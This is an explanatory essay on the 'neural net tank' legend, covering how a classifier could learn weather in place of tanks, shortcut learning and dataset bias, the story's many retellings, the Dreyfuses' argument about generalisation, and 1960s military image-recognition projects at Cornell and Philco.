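# The story of the neural network that learned the weather instead of tanks

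## What does the story say, and how could it happen?

The neural network tank story is a tale that teachers and researchers of artificial intelligence (AI) have told for more than thirty years. In it, a team trains a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network passes its test but fails when somebody else tries it, because it has learned to tell cloudy photographs from sunny ones. People tell the story to warn that a trained system can give right answers for a reason its makers did not intend. Many who tell it doubt that it happened, and *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects more than twenty versions, concludes that it probably did not.

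One of the fullest versions in that collection comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of advanced AI, who published it in 2008. In it, the US Army wants to detect camouflaged enemy tanks automatically. Researchers take 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They train a network on 50 of each kind until it outputs "yes" for every tank and "no" for every empty forest. Without further training, the network correctly classifies all 100 photographs they kept back. They hand it to the Pentagon, which soon returns it, complaining that the network did no better than chance in its own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days. Yudkowsky called this a parable that "might or might not be fact".

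### What training does

A computer stores a black-and-white photograph as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each point. A neural network multiplies these numbers by other numbers, its weights, and adds up the products. Larger networks pass the sums through further layers like this until a single output remains, in this case "tank" or "no tank". The weights start out random, so the first outputs are arbitrary. The researchers label each photograph with the right answer. During training, a procedure compares the network's output with the label and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, repeatedly, for all the photographs in the training set.

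The network's makers specify what they want only by labeling photographs, without defining a tank. Each label applies to a whole photograph, including the trees, light and film grain as well as any tank. The intended criterion is the property the makers want the network to respond to, and the learned criterion is the property it does respond to after training.

A very small network can classify every training photograph correctly without detecting tanks. Suppose it has a single unit, which adds up the weighted brightness of all n points and compares the sum with a threshold, and training has made all the weights equal. The sum then depends only on the average brightness, (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)/n, and the unit outputs "tank" whenever that average falls below some value θ. If every cloudy photograph is darker than every sunny one, a suitable θ gives the right answer on all 100 training photographs.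 Training then stops changing the weights because there is no error left to correct.

The researchers in the story followed normal good practice. They tested the network on photographs that they had collected together with the training photographs but had not trained it on. This is called a held-out test, and it is still the field's main measure of performance. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes the split between training and test data as the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes scores on shared tests of this kind as the dominant method for evaluating models.

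### Why the held-out test could not reveal the fault

Sort the 200 photographs by what they contain and by the weather:

| | Cloudy | Sunny |
|---|---|---|
| Tank | 100 | 0 |
| No tank | 0 | 100 |

A rule that outputs "yes" if there is a tank and a rule that outputs "yes" if the sky is cloudy give different outputs only for a tank in sunshine or an empty forest under cloud. The 200 photographs include neither case, so the two rules agree on all of them and on any selection from them. There are about 10⁵⁸ ways to hold back 50 photographs of each kind, and the two rules would have scored the same with any of them. Taking 20,000 photographs on the same days would not have helped.

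Weather here is a confound, a property that accompanies the label in the collected data but need not elsewhere. A learned criterion that relies on a confound is a shortcut. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, connect such faults with what statisticians call a lack of positivity, meaning roughly that some of the combinations needed never occur in the data.

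The "cloudy" rule is wrong only on photographs of tanks in sunshine and of empty forest under cloud. If these make up a share d of a collection, the rule scores 1 − d. In the researchers' photographs d is 0, so the score is 100%. If the Pentagon's photographs were spread evenly over the four combinations of tank and weather, d would be one half and the score would be 50%, which is chance. The score would still be 50% with an uneven spread, however rare the sunshine, as long as half the photographs contained tanks and the weather was the same mixture with and without them. For example, if they were all taken on one grey afternoon, the network would output "tank" every time and be right on half of them.

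Real collections are seldom this clean. Suppose 90% of the tank photographs and 10% of the empty ones are cloudy. The table gives the count for several collections of 100 photographs, half of them with tanks.

| Collection | Tank, cloudy | Tank, sunny | Empty, cloudy | Empty, sunny | "Cloudy" rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held out, as in the story | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Held out, 90% confound | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 90 |
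| New, balanced | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| New, pairing reversed | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

A network that follows the weather could score 90% on held-out data and look like a decent tank detector with room for improvement, yet be useless on balanced data. Because the confound is only partial, the network could also follow the weather and memorise the ten exceptions among its training photographs. It would then score 100% in training and about 90% on the held-out test, and its makers would probably attribute the gap to having too few photographs.

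When the confound is partial, rather than total as in the story, the held-out data include some tanks in sunshine and so contain evidence of the fault. If the researchers sort the results by weather, they will see that a network following the "cloudy" rule catches all 45 tanks under cloud and misses all 5 in sunshine. D'Amour and colleagues call this kind of check a stratified evaluation. Somebody has to think of weather beforehand, or at least look hard at the mistakes, and five photographs are not many to go on.

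Researchers now build collections like these on purpose. *Learning Not to Learn* (2018) divides photographs of pets into one training set of bright dogs and dark cats and another of dark dogs and bright cats, and uses a test set without the colour bias. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) adds a highlighted background pixel to images of handwritten digits, with its position depending on the digit. The pixel appears in both the training images and the held-out images used to pick the best network, so a network that relies on it scores very well throughout development. Two further test sets reveal the problem, one without the pixel and one in which its position corresponds to the wrong digit.

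### Why this is not overfitting

Overfitting is a different fault from the one in the story, although the word may come to mind when a network passes in the laboratory and fails in use. A network overfits when it fits peculiarities of individual training examples, such as a broken branch in one photograph or a scratch on the negative of another. Yudkowsky's telling addresses the possibility that the network stored each of the 100 training photographs as a special case. Such a network would have to guess on new photographs, so it would get about 50 of the 100 held-out photographs right. The probability of guessing all 100 correctly is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or roughly 1 in 10³⁰.

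The researchers' test therefore ruled out memorising. Since the network gave 100 correct answers out of 100, one can also say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 3%. But that estimate applies only to further photographs from the same source, which show tanks under cloud and empty forest in sunshine.

The problem in the story is dataset bias, a systematic difference between the collected data and the conditions in which people will use the system. Adding more photographs from the same days would reduce overfitting, because it makes memorising harder, but it would not reduce the bias. Finding the bias requires an external test, on examples collected separately, at another place or time or by other people. The Pentagon's trial was a test of this kind. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) describes the usual form of the test, which it credits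 to Torralba and Efros in 2011. Researchers train a model on one dataset, test it on another, and treat a drop in accuracy as a sign of bias.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) lists "tank legend" among the older names for the problem and groups the rules a network could follow into nested sets. Some rules fit the training data, and some of those also pass a held-out test. Rules that fit the training data but fail the test are cases of overfitting. Of the rules that pass, only some keep working on data that differ systematically from the training data, and the rest are shortcuts.

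Researchers trained a simple three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller, so a network could solve the task by shape, by counting white pixels or by location. The held-out pictures kept the same arrangement, so they could not show which method the network used. It had learned location, much as the network in the tank story learned the weather. When the researchers broke the link between location and shape, its performance fell to random guessing. The code is public, so anyone can repeat the experiment.

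*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* points out that some retellings confuse the two faults. In these, the network already fails on held-out photographs, which is a sign of overfitting, but the teller blames the weather. That makes little sense if the held-out photographs were taken on the same days as the rest, because a network that had learned the weather would have classified them correctly. If they were taken on other days, the teller has left out the successful held-out test, which was the reason competent people trusted the network.

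### The moral as three claims

The lesson people draw from the tank story contains three separate claims, each of which could be true or false regardless of whether the story happened.

One is that a good score does not determine which criterion the network has learned. The two rules in the table show this, since they score alike. D'Amour and colleagues offer evidence that it matters a good deal in practice. They trained sets of networks that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights. The networks did equally well on held-out data but behaved differently on tests designed to probe them. This happened in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. In the story, two teams with the same 200 photographs and the same method might therefore get networks that had learned different criteria,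 and neither team could tell from its score.

The wrong network can even score higher. If the camouflage completely hides one tank in ten, a perfect detector of visible tanks gets 95 of the 100 held-out photographs right, and the weather rule gets all 100. D'Amour and colleagues treat this as a separate, structural kind of failure, in which a network can get the best possible score on the collected data only by using the confound. Military recognition has a related problem today. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) reviews evidence that training and test images share the same background in a standard set of radar images of vehicles, on which accuracy has been near 99% for years.

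Another claim is that nobody can easily read the learned criterion from the weights. Fraser (1998), whose version is nearly identical to Yudkowsky's, treats this as the whole point of the story and holds that a trained network with more than a few dozen neurons (its adding units) is virtually impossible to analyse. A computing textbook by Linda Null and Julie Lobur, which also tells the story, puts the limit at 10 to 20 neurons. Neither source gives a measurement to support its figure. The claim is plainly false for the single-unit light meter, whose equal weights immediately show what it measures, but it becomes more plausible as networks gain more weights and layers. In Fraser's telling, nobody can explain the failure for a long time, until someone notices the weather in the photographs.

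The remaining claim is that the difference between the two criteria shows only when conditions change. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and critic of AI, and Stuart Dreyfus published a version of the story in 1992. They wrote that one could describe such a net as having "all along been acting on a different definition", which the new pictures only reveal. On this view, the network works the same way at the Pentagon as it did in the laboratory, but on different photographs.

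New photographs expose the fault only if they break the link between tanks and weather. If a second expedition again photographed tanks under cloud and empty forest in sunshine, the network would pass this external test. With most real data, though, new photographs aren't strictly necessary. With the 90% confound, the held-out photographs already include the exceptions, and a researcher could find the fault by sorting the errors by weather.

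## How has the story been told, and what has it been used to teach?

The argument that the tank story usually illustrates appeared in print before any known printed version of the story. In their 1988 essay on the revival of neural networks, *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart asked what it means for a network to generalise correctly. Their example was the "continue this sequence" question in intelligence tests, which always has more than one possible answer. Four years later they published much the same passage in a version that included the tank story.

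By then people were already telling the story aloud, if later recollections are right. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes a reader who remembered hearing it from a lecturer in 1990, and Chris Brew, who recalled in 2017 that he had heard a version in 1984 with pigeons instead of a neural network.

The earliest version with a public date comes from television. The BBC and WGBH, a Boston station, made a series on the history of computers, which aired in Britain in 1991 as *The Dream Machine*. CosmoLearning's *The Machine that Changed the World* (the series' American title) outlines the fourth episode, *The Thinking Machine*, and lists a "tank recognition failure" between a self-driving vehicle and a network that reads text aloud. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* dates the broadcast to 8 November, but that was a Friday and the series aired on Sundays. December is almost certainly right,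 because a listing for the episode gives Sunday 8 December and Movie Browser's *The Dream Machine* puts the next episode a week later. Hubert Dreyfus, who was among the people interviewed, may well have told the story on screen. Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who later told his own version, was also interviewed.

### From legend to textbook

Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992), in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, introduced the story as "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications" (connectionism is another name for work on neural networks). The same year, Dreyfus (1992) retold it in *What Computers Still Can't Do* in nearly the same words but without "the legend of", so people who read only that book would have taken the story for history. Jeff Kaufman pointed out the omission in *Detecting Tanks* (2015).

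In 1994, Royston Goodacre and two colleagues included the story in a tutorial for chemists and credited *Horizon*, the BBC's science programme. They may have meant a *Horizon* film or misremembered *The Dream Machine*. Hugh Cartwright repeated their account almost word for word in a 2000 book on data analysis. Fernando Pereira, however, called the story "possibly apocryphal" in a 1994 message to RISKS, an internet digest about the dangers of computer systems, and asked whether anyone knew if it had happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* reproduces all three passages.

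Fraser's 1998 web page gave the story many of the details that now seem standard. In this version, the Pentagon wants a camera on every tank to warn the crew of enemies behind trees. The team takes 200 photographs and locks half of them in a vault. The military ends up the "proud owner" of a multi-million-dollar computer that can tell whether it is sunny. Linda Null and Julie Lobur's computing textbook, first published in 2003, also has 200 photographs, half of them kept "secret", and a government that is the "proud owner" of a very expensive weather detector. Either the textbook drew on Fraser's page or both drew on the same earlier text. Fraser wrote that the story "might be apocryphal, but it doesn't really matter", whereas Null and Lobur state as fact that the US military carried out the project. This is the second time a later version left out a doubt expressed in an earlier one.

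Their version also has a technical flaw. They describe a network with one output for each point of the picture, which should be 1 where the point belongs to a tank and 0 elsewhere, and say that the military's project was exactly like this. But a network trained that way could not have succeeded by measuring the weather, because its labels would have shown where the tank was in each photograph. The story works only if each photograph has a single label.

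Around 2000, a different plot appeared, in which the network has to tell one side's tanks from the other's. In a software tutorial by Daniel Franklin and Philippe Crochat, the Soviet tanks are in bright sunshine and the American tanks are under cloud. A 2002 lecture at Rice University moved the story to the Gulf War of 1991 and put the network in charge of unmanned tanks. In Gordon Rugg's statistics textbook (2007), the system fails while a NATO team is demonstrating it to the officers whose funding the team needs. In these versions a mistake can mean firing on one's own side, which makes the story more dramatic. Tomaso Poggio, who directed a research centre on brains and machines at MIT, told a milder version to the *New York Times* in 2017.

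The table lists twelve tellings. The wording of most comes from *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, and that of another comes from *Those Silly AI programs* (Miller, 2005), a message to a robotics newsgroup.

| Telling | Army and period | Pictures | To be told apart | Cue | How the fault came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992 | "The army", early perceptron days | Woods | Tanks, no tanks | Tanks in sunshine | New pictures of the same woods |
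| Goodacre and colleagues, 1994 | Not given | Forest scenes | Tanks, no tanks | Tanks in sunshine | New set of pictures |
| Pereira, 1994 | US defence contractor | Scenes with vegetation | Tanks, no tanks | Average brightness | Client's own pictures |
| Fraser, 1998 | Pentagon, 1980s | 200 photographs of trees | Tanks, no tanks | Tanks under cloud | New set ordered by the Pentagon |
| Ilachinski, 2001 | US Army, "recently" | Grassland, swamp, concrete | Tanks, no tanks | Tanks under cloud or in shadow | Pictures outside the training set |
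| Rice lecture, 2002 | US military, Gulf War | Posed pictures and spy photographs | Friendly, enemy tanks | Friendly tanks under blue sky | Robot tanks fire at everything or nothing |
| Null and Lobur, 2003 | US military, no date | 200 photographs of landscape | Tanks, no tanks | Tanks under cloud | More tests for the Pentagon |
| Miller, 2005 | Not given | One location | Tanks, other vehicles | Tanks in the morning | "Real data" |
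| Hayles, 2006 | "The army", no date | Real tanks and plywood copies | Real, pretend tanks | Clouds | Both kinds in one landscape |
| Rugg, 2007 | NATO, Cold War | Arizona and the steppes | NATO, Warsaw Pact tanks | NATO tanks in sunshine | Failed demonstration |
| Whitby, 2012 | "The army", no date | Firing range with dunes | Tanks, no tanks | Morning shadows | "Tank" for a tank nobody could see |
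| Poggio, 2017 | US Army, no date | Not given | American, Russian tanks | American tanks in sunshine | Analysts realise later |

The tanks stand in sunshine in some versions and under cloud in others, depending largely on the date. Among the versions that compare tanks with empty scenery, every one printed before 1998 that gives the weather puts the tanks in sunshine, including a 1997 book on business software by Vasant Dhar and Roger Stein that is not in the table. Fraser has the tanks under cloud, and so do most later versions of this plot, including Yudkowsky's. The reversal doesn't change the moral, because a network that measures light can output "tank" for bright pictures as easily as for dark ones, so someone repeating the story from memory had no reason to get the weather right. The detail is now mainly useful for showing which versions probably descend from Fraser's or a closely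 related one.

Blay Whitby's beginner's guide has the most unusual ending. The network correctly outputs "tank" for a photograph in which a sand dune hides the tank completely. The younger researchers expect a Nobel Prize, while the older ones suspect that something has gone wrong. The older ones are right, because the photographer had taken the tank pictures in the morning and the empty ones after lunch, and the network was using the angle of the shadows. The researchers discovered this from a photograph on which no genuine tank detector could have succeeded, without needing a separately collected set.

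### Bad data or an unreadable machine?

Goodacre and colleagues took the story as a warning to choose training and test sets that cover the variation in all relevant properties. Andrew Ilachinski, in a book on cellular automata, compared the army's photographs to a faulty random number generator, which spoils any simulation that relies on it. Pereira added that the problem isn't specific to neural networks and can affect any model trained from data, including a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of simple questions.

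Fraser, like Null and Lobur, blames the network instead, arguing that nobody can tell how it reaches its answers. Fraser also applies this to the stock market, where he says investors hesitate to trust their money to a system nobody understands, even when its first results are extremely good.

Pereira's decision tree helps separate these two lessons. Given the photographs in the story, a program that builds such trees might produce one with a single test, whether the average brightness is below a certain value. This tree would fail the Pentagon's trial just as the network did, but anyone who read it would see why. An unreadable network trained on well-mixed photographs might work well. So the fault in the story comes from the data, and the network's opacity only removes one chance to notice it in time.

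Some of the versions collected in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* explain how the team found the cue the network had learned. Usually someone looks at the photographs again, which the team could have done before handing the system over. Nobody in any of the collected versions finds the cue by examining the network.

Following the chemists' rule requires knowing which properties are relevant. The many candidates in different versions of the story include the colour of the sky, the angle of the shadows and the sharpness of the picture. In a version posted on Reddit in 2015, the US Army trains missile sensors on NATO tanks in northern Germany, and the sensors learn to respond to trees. They then register other vehicles in the same forests as tanks and miss real tanks in the desert. Balancing cloud and sunshine during training would not have prevented this.

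Miller was replying to a man who had told a similar story but could not remember where he had heard it. In that story, a Japanese subway operator trains a network to close the turnstiles when a camera shows a crowded platform. It works for months, then closes them on a public holiday when hardly anyone is there, because it has learned to read the station clock.

Other writers have used the tank story to make points outside engineering. Dennis Polis, in a 2012 book about God and the mind, cites it as proof that neural network training is "mindless" and that human programmers supply all its goals. N. Katherine Hayles, a literary scholar, draws almost the opposite conclusion from the same story, which doesn't favour either reading. She thinks it shows that a device can divide the world into its own categories, which might enrich human perception but might also produce machines that see things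 in radically different ways from their trainers.

Poggio told the story for a more practical purpose, in a *New York Times* article about two Stanford researchers, Michal Kosinski and Yilun Wang, whose program was supposed to recognise gay people from photographs of their faces. Kosinski and Wang said that the program responded to grooming and to features such as the shape of the nose. Poggio's story suggested that it might be responding to something else. The article raised the possibility that this was picture quality, since another researcher had found that gay people tend to post higher-quality pictures on dating sites. Kosinski replied that he and Wang had gone to great lengths to exclude such effects. Poggio's use of the story is fair whether or not the story is true, because it raises a possibility that somebody can check. The story is not evidence of how likely that possibility was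 in the Stanford study.

### What the Dreyfuses concluded

The Dreyfuses drew the most ambitious lesson and developed it over the essay, the article and the book. They start from a premise they believed all network researchers accepted, that an intelligent network must generalise. After enough examples that go with one output, it should give that output for further inputs of the same type. But the examples don't determine what counts as the same type. The designer has a definition in mind and counts the training a success if the network's answers fit it. If they don't fit, the Dreyfuses write, one could "equally well say" that the network has been using a different definition all along.

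Dreyfus goes further in the book, where he calls detecting shadows "just as legitimate as detecting tanks". He still thinks some generalisations are more sensible than others, because a community of people can share them. We normally see symmetrical objects as similar, he says, because of the bodies we have. If a system treated mirror images as different but grouped together all objects that cast the same shadow or had some red on them, we would call it stupid, because nobody could teach it our practices or learn anything from its own.

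Researchers had an answer to this, which the Dreyfuses discuss. A designer can restrict a network to learning only certain rules, which researchers call its hypothesis space. With enough examples, only the rule the designer wanted will fit. The Dreyfuses accept that this works for toy problems. They object that in real situations people generalise in ways that suit the context, whereas a network confined to rules chosen beforehand has only the intelligence its designer gave it for one context.

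Dreyfus and Dreyfus conclude that a network will generalise as people do only if it shares the features that make people generalise alike. They state this more firmly in some texts than in others. In 1988 they wrote that "perhaps" a network must share the brain's size, architecture and initial connections. They added that to learn from its own experience, it would also need human desires and emotions and a body that can be injured. The 1992 article drops the "perhaps", adds "socialization" to the list and uses the tank story as the illustration. The book says, directly after the story, that a network must share our commonsense understanding. Two pages later it repeats the claim about the brain, again with "perhaps".

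Dreyfus and Dreyfus also made an argument in the article that does not depend on tanks. A network has so many adjustable weights that even tens of thousands of examples do not determine them. Two networks can therefore agree on every training case and "completely" disagree on new ones, depending on details such as their starting weights. Human experts learn from different cases, yet they tend to agree. The Dreyfuses' explanation was that beginners in a subject learn the same rules, such as a chess player's rules about controlling the centre of the board, and that these leave similar traces in their brains. Later experience replaces the rules but builds on those traces. They concluded that a network should learn concepts before cases, but admitted that nobody knew how to arrange this.

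### Does the argument hold?

The claim about definitions is right about the network in the story. Its training labels fit "tank" and "sunny" equally well (in the Dreyfuses' version the tanks stand in sunshine), and nothing in its training favoured one over the other. Even if its rule counts as another definition, the network still failed as the tank detector the army wanted.

The claim also holds only if the weather matches the label in every training example. If there are exceptions, a network that follows the weather misclassifies some of the examples its makers gave it, so one can no longer "equally well" say that it has a different definition.

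The description also fits too many networks. One that memorised its training photographs and guessed at the rest could be said to follow its own definition, consisting of whatever it happened to answer. The description is informative in the tank story only because the other definition is short and anyone who knows the network learned the weather can predict its output for a new photograph, which nobody could do for the network that guessed.

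The tank story gives little support to the conclusion that a network must resemble a human being, because the researchers could fix the fault by changing the photographs, without giving the network a body or an upbringing. If tanks and empty woods each appeared equally often in sun and under cloud, measuring the light would give the right answer only half the time. The same network would then have to find a better rule or fail in the laboratory, where the researchers would notice.

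Dreyfus replies in his book that in training of this kind, the intelligence comes from the person who chooses the examples, and the network merely stores it in its weights. That reasonably describes the mixed photographs, because someone had to think of the weather. But the team could instead toss a coin before each photograph to decide whether the tank drives into the clearing. The tank's presence would then not depend on the clouds, the shadows or the film, even if nobody had considered them. A coin toss wouldn't remove clues that the tank itself creates, such as tracks in the mud, so the researchers would still have to judge which of those matter.

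Being human doesn't guarantee the right generalisation either. Alongside the tank story, Hayles tells one about American soldiers in the Gulf War who had trained on simulators in which flames shot out of a tank once they had destroyed it. Real Iraqi tanks did not always burn, and the soldiers are said to have kept firing, using four or five times the ammunition they needed on some of them. Hayles says this story may also be apocryphal, so it can't count as evidence, but it is easy to believe even though the soldiers had human brains, bodies and upbringings.

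Collins (1996), in *Embedded or embodied*, a review of Dreyfus's book, accepts the book's arguments and predictions as valid but finds three essential faults in it. The review's title points to a choice between a body and a place in society as the human quality that is supposed to make the difference. A place in society seems the more useful of the two in the tank story. A person who saw the 200 photographs labelled only "yes" or "no" might well settle on the weather. Knowing that the army had ordered the work would steer that person towards tanks.

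The argument about disagreeing networks has held up better, and experiments by D'Amour and colleagues largely support it. "Completely" was too strong, since the networks in those experiments agreed on most ordinary cases. Researchers have adopted something like the Dreyfuses' remedy, though without the rules. As *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* describes, someone with only a few hundred photographs typically starts with a network already trained on over a million varied ones, then trains it further on the specific task. Such networks share their early training, much as the Dreyfuses' chess players do, but that training consists of labelled pictures, and nobody has taught them a concept of a tank.

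## What did the tank-recognition machines of the 1960s do?

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus set their version of the story in the early days of the perceptron, a trainable classifier that adds up weighted inputs and compares the sum with a threshold. American military and intelligence agencies did pay for such machines in the early 1960s, and tanks were among the objects they wanted to find. Reconnaissance cameras produced so much film that engineers hoped a machine could sort it first, discarding empty frames and passing the rest to human interpreters.

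Several of the engineers' reports survive. In most of the systems they describe, other equipment processed the photograph before it reached the trainable part. Whether a machine could have learned the weather depends largely on that processing.

### The perceptron and the CIA's briefings

The Mark I Perceptron, which the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory built to Frank Rosenblatt's design, took in pictures through a grid of 400 photocells. A. E. Murray described experiments with it in *Perceptron Applications in Photo Interpretation* (*Photogrammetric Engineering*, September 1961). A later engineering paper, *Design of a Photo Interpretation Automaton*, cites Murray as having shown that a simple linear classifier could recognise "silhouetted, stylized objects" of military interest. The later paper survives as an attachment to the CIA's *Report on Perceptron and Conflex Concerning Automated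 Image Recognition* (1963).

Silhouettes have no sky or shadows, so the weather could not have been a cue in these experiments. Average brightness could have been, because it depends on how much of the white frame the black shape covers. If every ship covered 30% of the frame and every aircraft 15%, a unit with 400 equal weights would separate them perfectly without using their shapes. The paper that cites Murray mentions no scores and no check for this.

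The CIA report is a memorandum dated 2 April 1963. Staff of the agency's photographic intelligence centre wrote it after attending two briefings in March. O'Connor's 2022 archival history dates the centre's own perceptron project to 1963–1966, so the memorandum comes from its beginning. At one briefing, the staff learned that the perceptron's developers were now working mainly on preparing images. Other systems were to detect the objects in a photograph, isolate them and convert them to a standard form, so that the perceptron would only have to recognise them.

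*Design of a Photo Interpretation Automaton* explains why this was necessary. Existing machines could recognise a single object on a plain ground, but an aerial photograph contains many objects of different sizes, some of them touching or joined by shadows. The engineers therefore wrote programs to turn each photograph into separate black shapes on white. One program surrounded every point with a square frame of neighbouring points and calculated their mean brightness m and standard deviation σ, a measure of how much they vary. It marked the central point, of brightness A, as part of an object if

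|A − m| ≥ max(1, 2σ).

A point therefore had to differ from its surroundings by at least twice their usual variation, and by at least one brightness level out of the sixteen the equipment could record. Lightening the whole photograph by a constant amount changes A and m equally, so the result stays the same. Multiplying every brightness by the same factor doesn't change the result either, unless the contrast is so faint that the one-level minimum matters.

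The engineers tried frames 8, 16 and 32 points wide on one photograph and printed the marked points as asterisks. The middle size reproduced a group of buildings well, while the smallest broke them into pieces and the largest ran them together. Only the largest frame picked up a ramp for launching seaplanes. The printout showed what the program had responded to, and its designers had chosen the rule themselves. A perceptron that received only these shapes could not have measured the overall brightness of the scene, but sunshine could still have affected its input, because the program marks features such as dark shadows on pale ground.

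The other briefing was about CONFLEX I, or "conditioned reflex computer", a rival machine whose prototype dated from November 1962. Its makers gave a demonstration that the CIA staff called impressive, in which the machine learned to identify pictures of people who worked for an organisation whose name is redacted in the released copy. The staff did not record how many pictures there were or whether the machine had seen them before. If there were only a handful of fixed portraits, the machine could have told them apart by almost any difference, such as one print being lighter than another. The staff mentioned no test for this in their memorandum.

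The CIA's staff thought the perceptron work was thorough but slow, and believed a young group like CONFLEX's might produce the first practical device for recognising targets. They also noted that the Navy could not pay for one of the programmes, evidently the perceptron, after June.

### How Philco's system worked

The Philco Corporation of Blue Bell, Pennsylvania, worked on recognising tanks in aerial photographs for the US Army. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* proposes that the story began with this project. Harley and colleagues (1962) described the early research in a report to the Army. Kanal and Randall (1964), in *Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis*, then applied a two-level classifier to what they called complex targets in aerial photographs. Harley, Kanal and Randall gave the reasons for the design in *System Considerations for Automatic Imagery Screening* (1968),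 which Agrawala reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977).

Processing began with the Laplacian, an operation that replaces the brightness of each point with a measure of how far it differs from its neighbours. A common digital version multiplies the point's brightness by four and subtracts the brightness of the points above, below, left and right of it. The table shows the result for a bright point on a darker background, under three kinds of light.

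| Light | Point | Each neighbour | Average of the five | Laplacian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 50 | 58 | 160 |
| Darker by 30 throughout | 60 | 20 | 28 | 160 |
| Half as bright throughout | 45 | 25 | 29 | 80 |

The average falls by about half in both of the darker pictures, so a network that received the raw brightness could tell them from the original. But the Laplacian is the same in the first two pictures. Harley and colleagues knew this when they chose it, and wrote that it "eliminates absolute brightness scale" along with slow changes across the picture, which they thought mattered little for screening.

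The last row shows a lighting difference that the Laplacian does not remove. Dimming a scene by a constant factor reduces its contrast, and the Laplacian shrinks by the same factor. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* says Kanal and Randall used the operation to reduce each picture to two values or to edges. If they did so with a fixed cut-off of 100, the point in the table would count as an edge in the original light but not when the light was halved. A dim picture would then have fewer edges than a bright one. Shadows would also add edges on a sunny day, and in the Dreyfuses' version of the story the network learns to recognize shadows.

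The local feature units came after preprocessing. The 1968 paper illustrates them with a window of 12 by 25 points, large enough for a tank when each point covers a foot of ground. A single linear classifier for this window needs 300 weights. One that also uses pairs of points needs about 45,000, far too many to estimate from the few photographs of enemy equipment that the Army was likely to have. Harley, Kanal and Randall instead divided the window into 27 overlapping blocks of 5 by 6 points. Each block had its own classifier with 30 weights, which decided whether that part of the window looked like the corresponding part of a tank.

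A second level of classification then combined the 27 local decisions, each with its own weight. Because every sample photograph of a tank contains all 27 blocks, the designers could use the same samples for all the local units. They set aside separate samples for estimating the second-level weights. They reckoned that the whole task was about as hard as designing one classifier with 57 inputs (30 for a block and 27 for the second level) rather than one with 300.

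Instead of training the system by repeated correction, as in the story, the team calculated the weights from statistics of all the samples together. The standard method of this kind, Fisher's linear discriminant, sets the weights to

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀),

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average inputs for pictures with and without the target, and Σ describes how the inputs vary together within each group. An input that differs consistently between the groups tends to receive a large weight. Harley, Kanal and Randall argued that when all the samples are available at the start, repeated training can at best arrive at a result that one calculation would have given.

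This difference from the story matters less than it may seem, because Fisher's formula will use brightness just as repeated training would if every picture of a tank is brighter than every picture without one. The Laplacian protected Philco's system against that cue.

### Did Philco's machine recognise tanks?

Laveen Kanal recalled the project in a 1991 foreword, which *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* reproduces. He wrote that the method worked well enough in practice that the Army agency funding the previously open project classified the final reports, so the team could not publish the results. The funding the team had been promised then went to a group working on optical filtering, which uses light to compare a whole photograph with a target pattern.

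Kanal was writing nearly thirty years later about his own work, and he gave no scores. The Army's decision suggests that somebody there thought the results were valuable, but it doesn't show that the machine would have recognised tanks in photographs from another place. The decision also kept outsiders from examining the final tests.

The 1964 paper is a better guide to the experiments. According to the essay, the paper's image counts match those in the story, but neither the paper nor Kanal's recollection mentions a failure or a field trial. The aircraft seem to have flown too low for clouds to appear in the pictures, and the lighting seems to have been similar throughout. If so, the weather could not have distinguished the pictures with tanks from the others. This is an interpretation of the photographs, however, and the essay reports no experiment in which the team varied the light and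 measured the effect.

The team regarded uneven light as a problem. In 1968 Harley, Kanal and Randall pointed out that an optical system would have to compensate for changes in "average overall illumination" before it could decide whether a target was present. They had lost their funding to optics, which gave them a reason to find fault with it, but their point is correct because a fixed threshold on the amount of light gives different answers in brighter and darker pictures.

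They also set a standard of accuracy that makes the story's perfect score look modest. A typical frame covers 1,000 feet by 1,000 feet and has a million points where a target might be. At each point the machine must look for 100 kinds of target in 60 orientations, so it has six billion chances per frame to raise a false alarm. Interpreters could tolerate about one false alarm in 100 frames, so the chance of error in a single decision has to be below two in a trillion. A machine that was right in 99.9% of its decisions would still raise around six million false alarms per frame. The paper ends by warning that an experimental result of 90%, or even 99.9%, more often than not shows that a technique does not suit the problem.

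Searching whole frames would also reveal whether a machine was following the weather. A tank and the empty ground around it are under the same sky, so a machine that only measured brightness would report tanks all over a dark frame, or nowhere in it. The network in the story isn't tested this way because it gives only one answer for each photograph. Philco's engineers could hardly have run such a search on a large scale at the time. They estimated that a general-purpose computer needed 21 days for one frame, and in 1968 they were still arguing that somebody should build a faster prototype.

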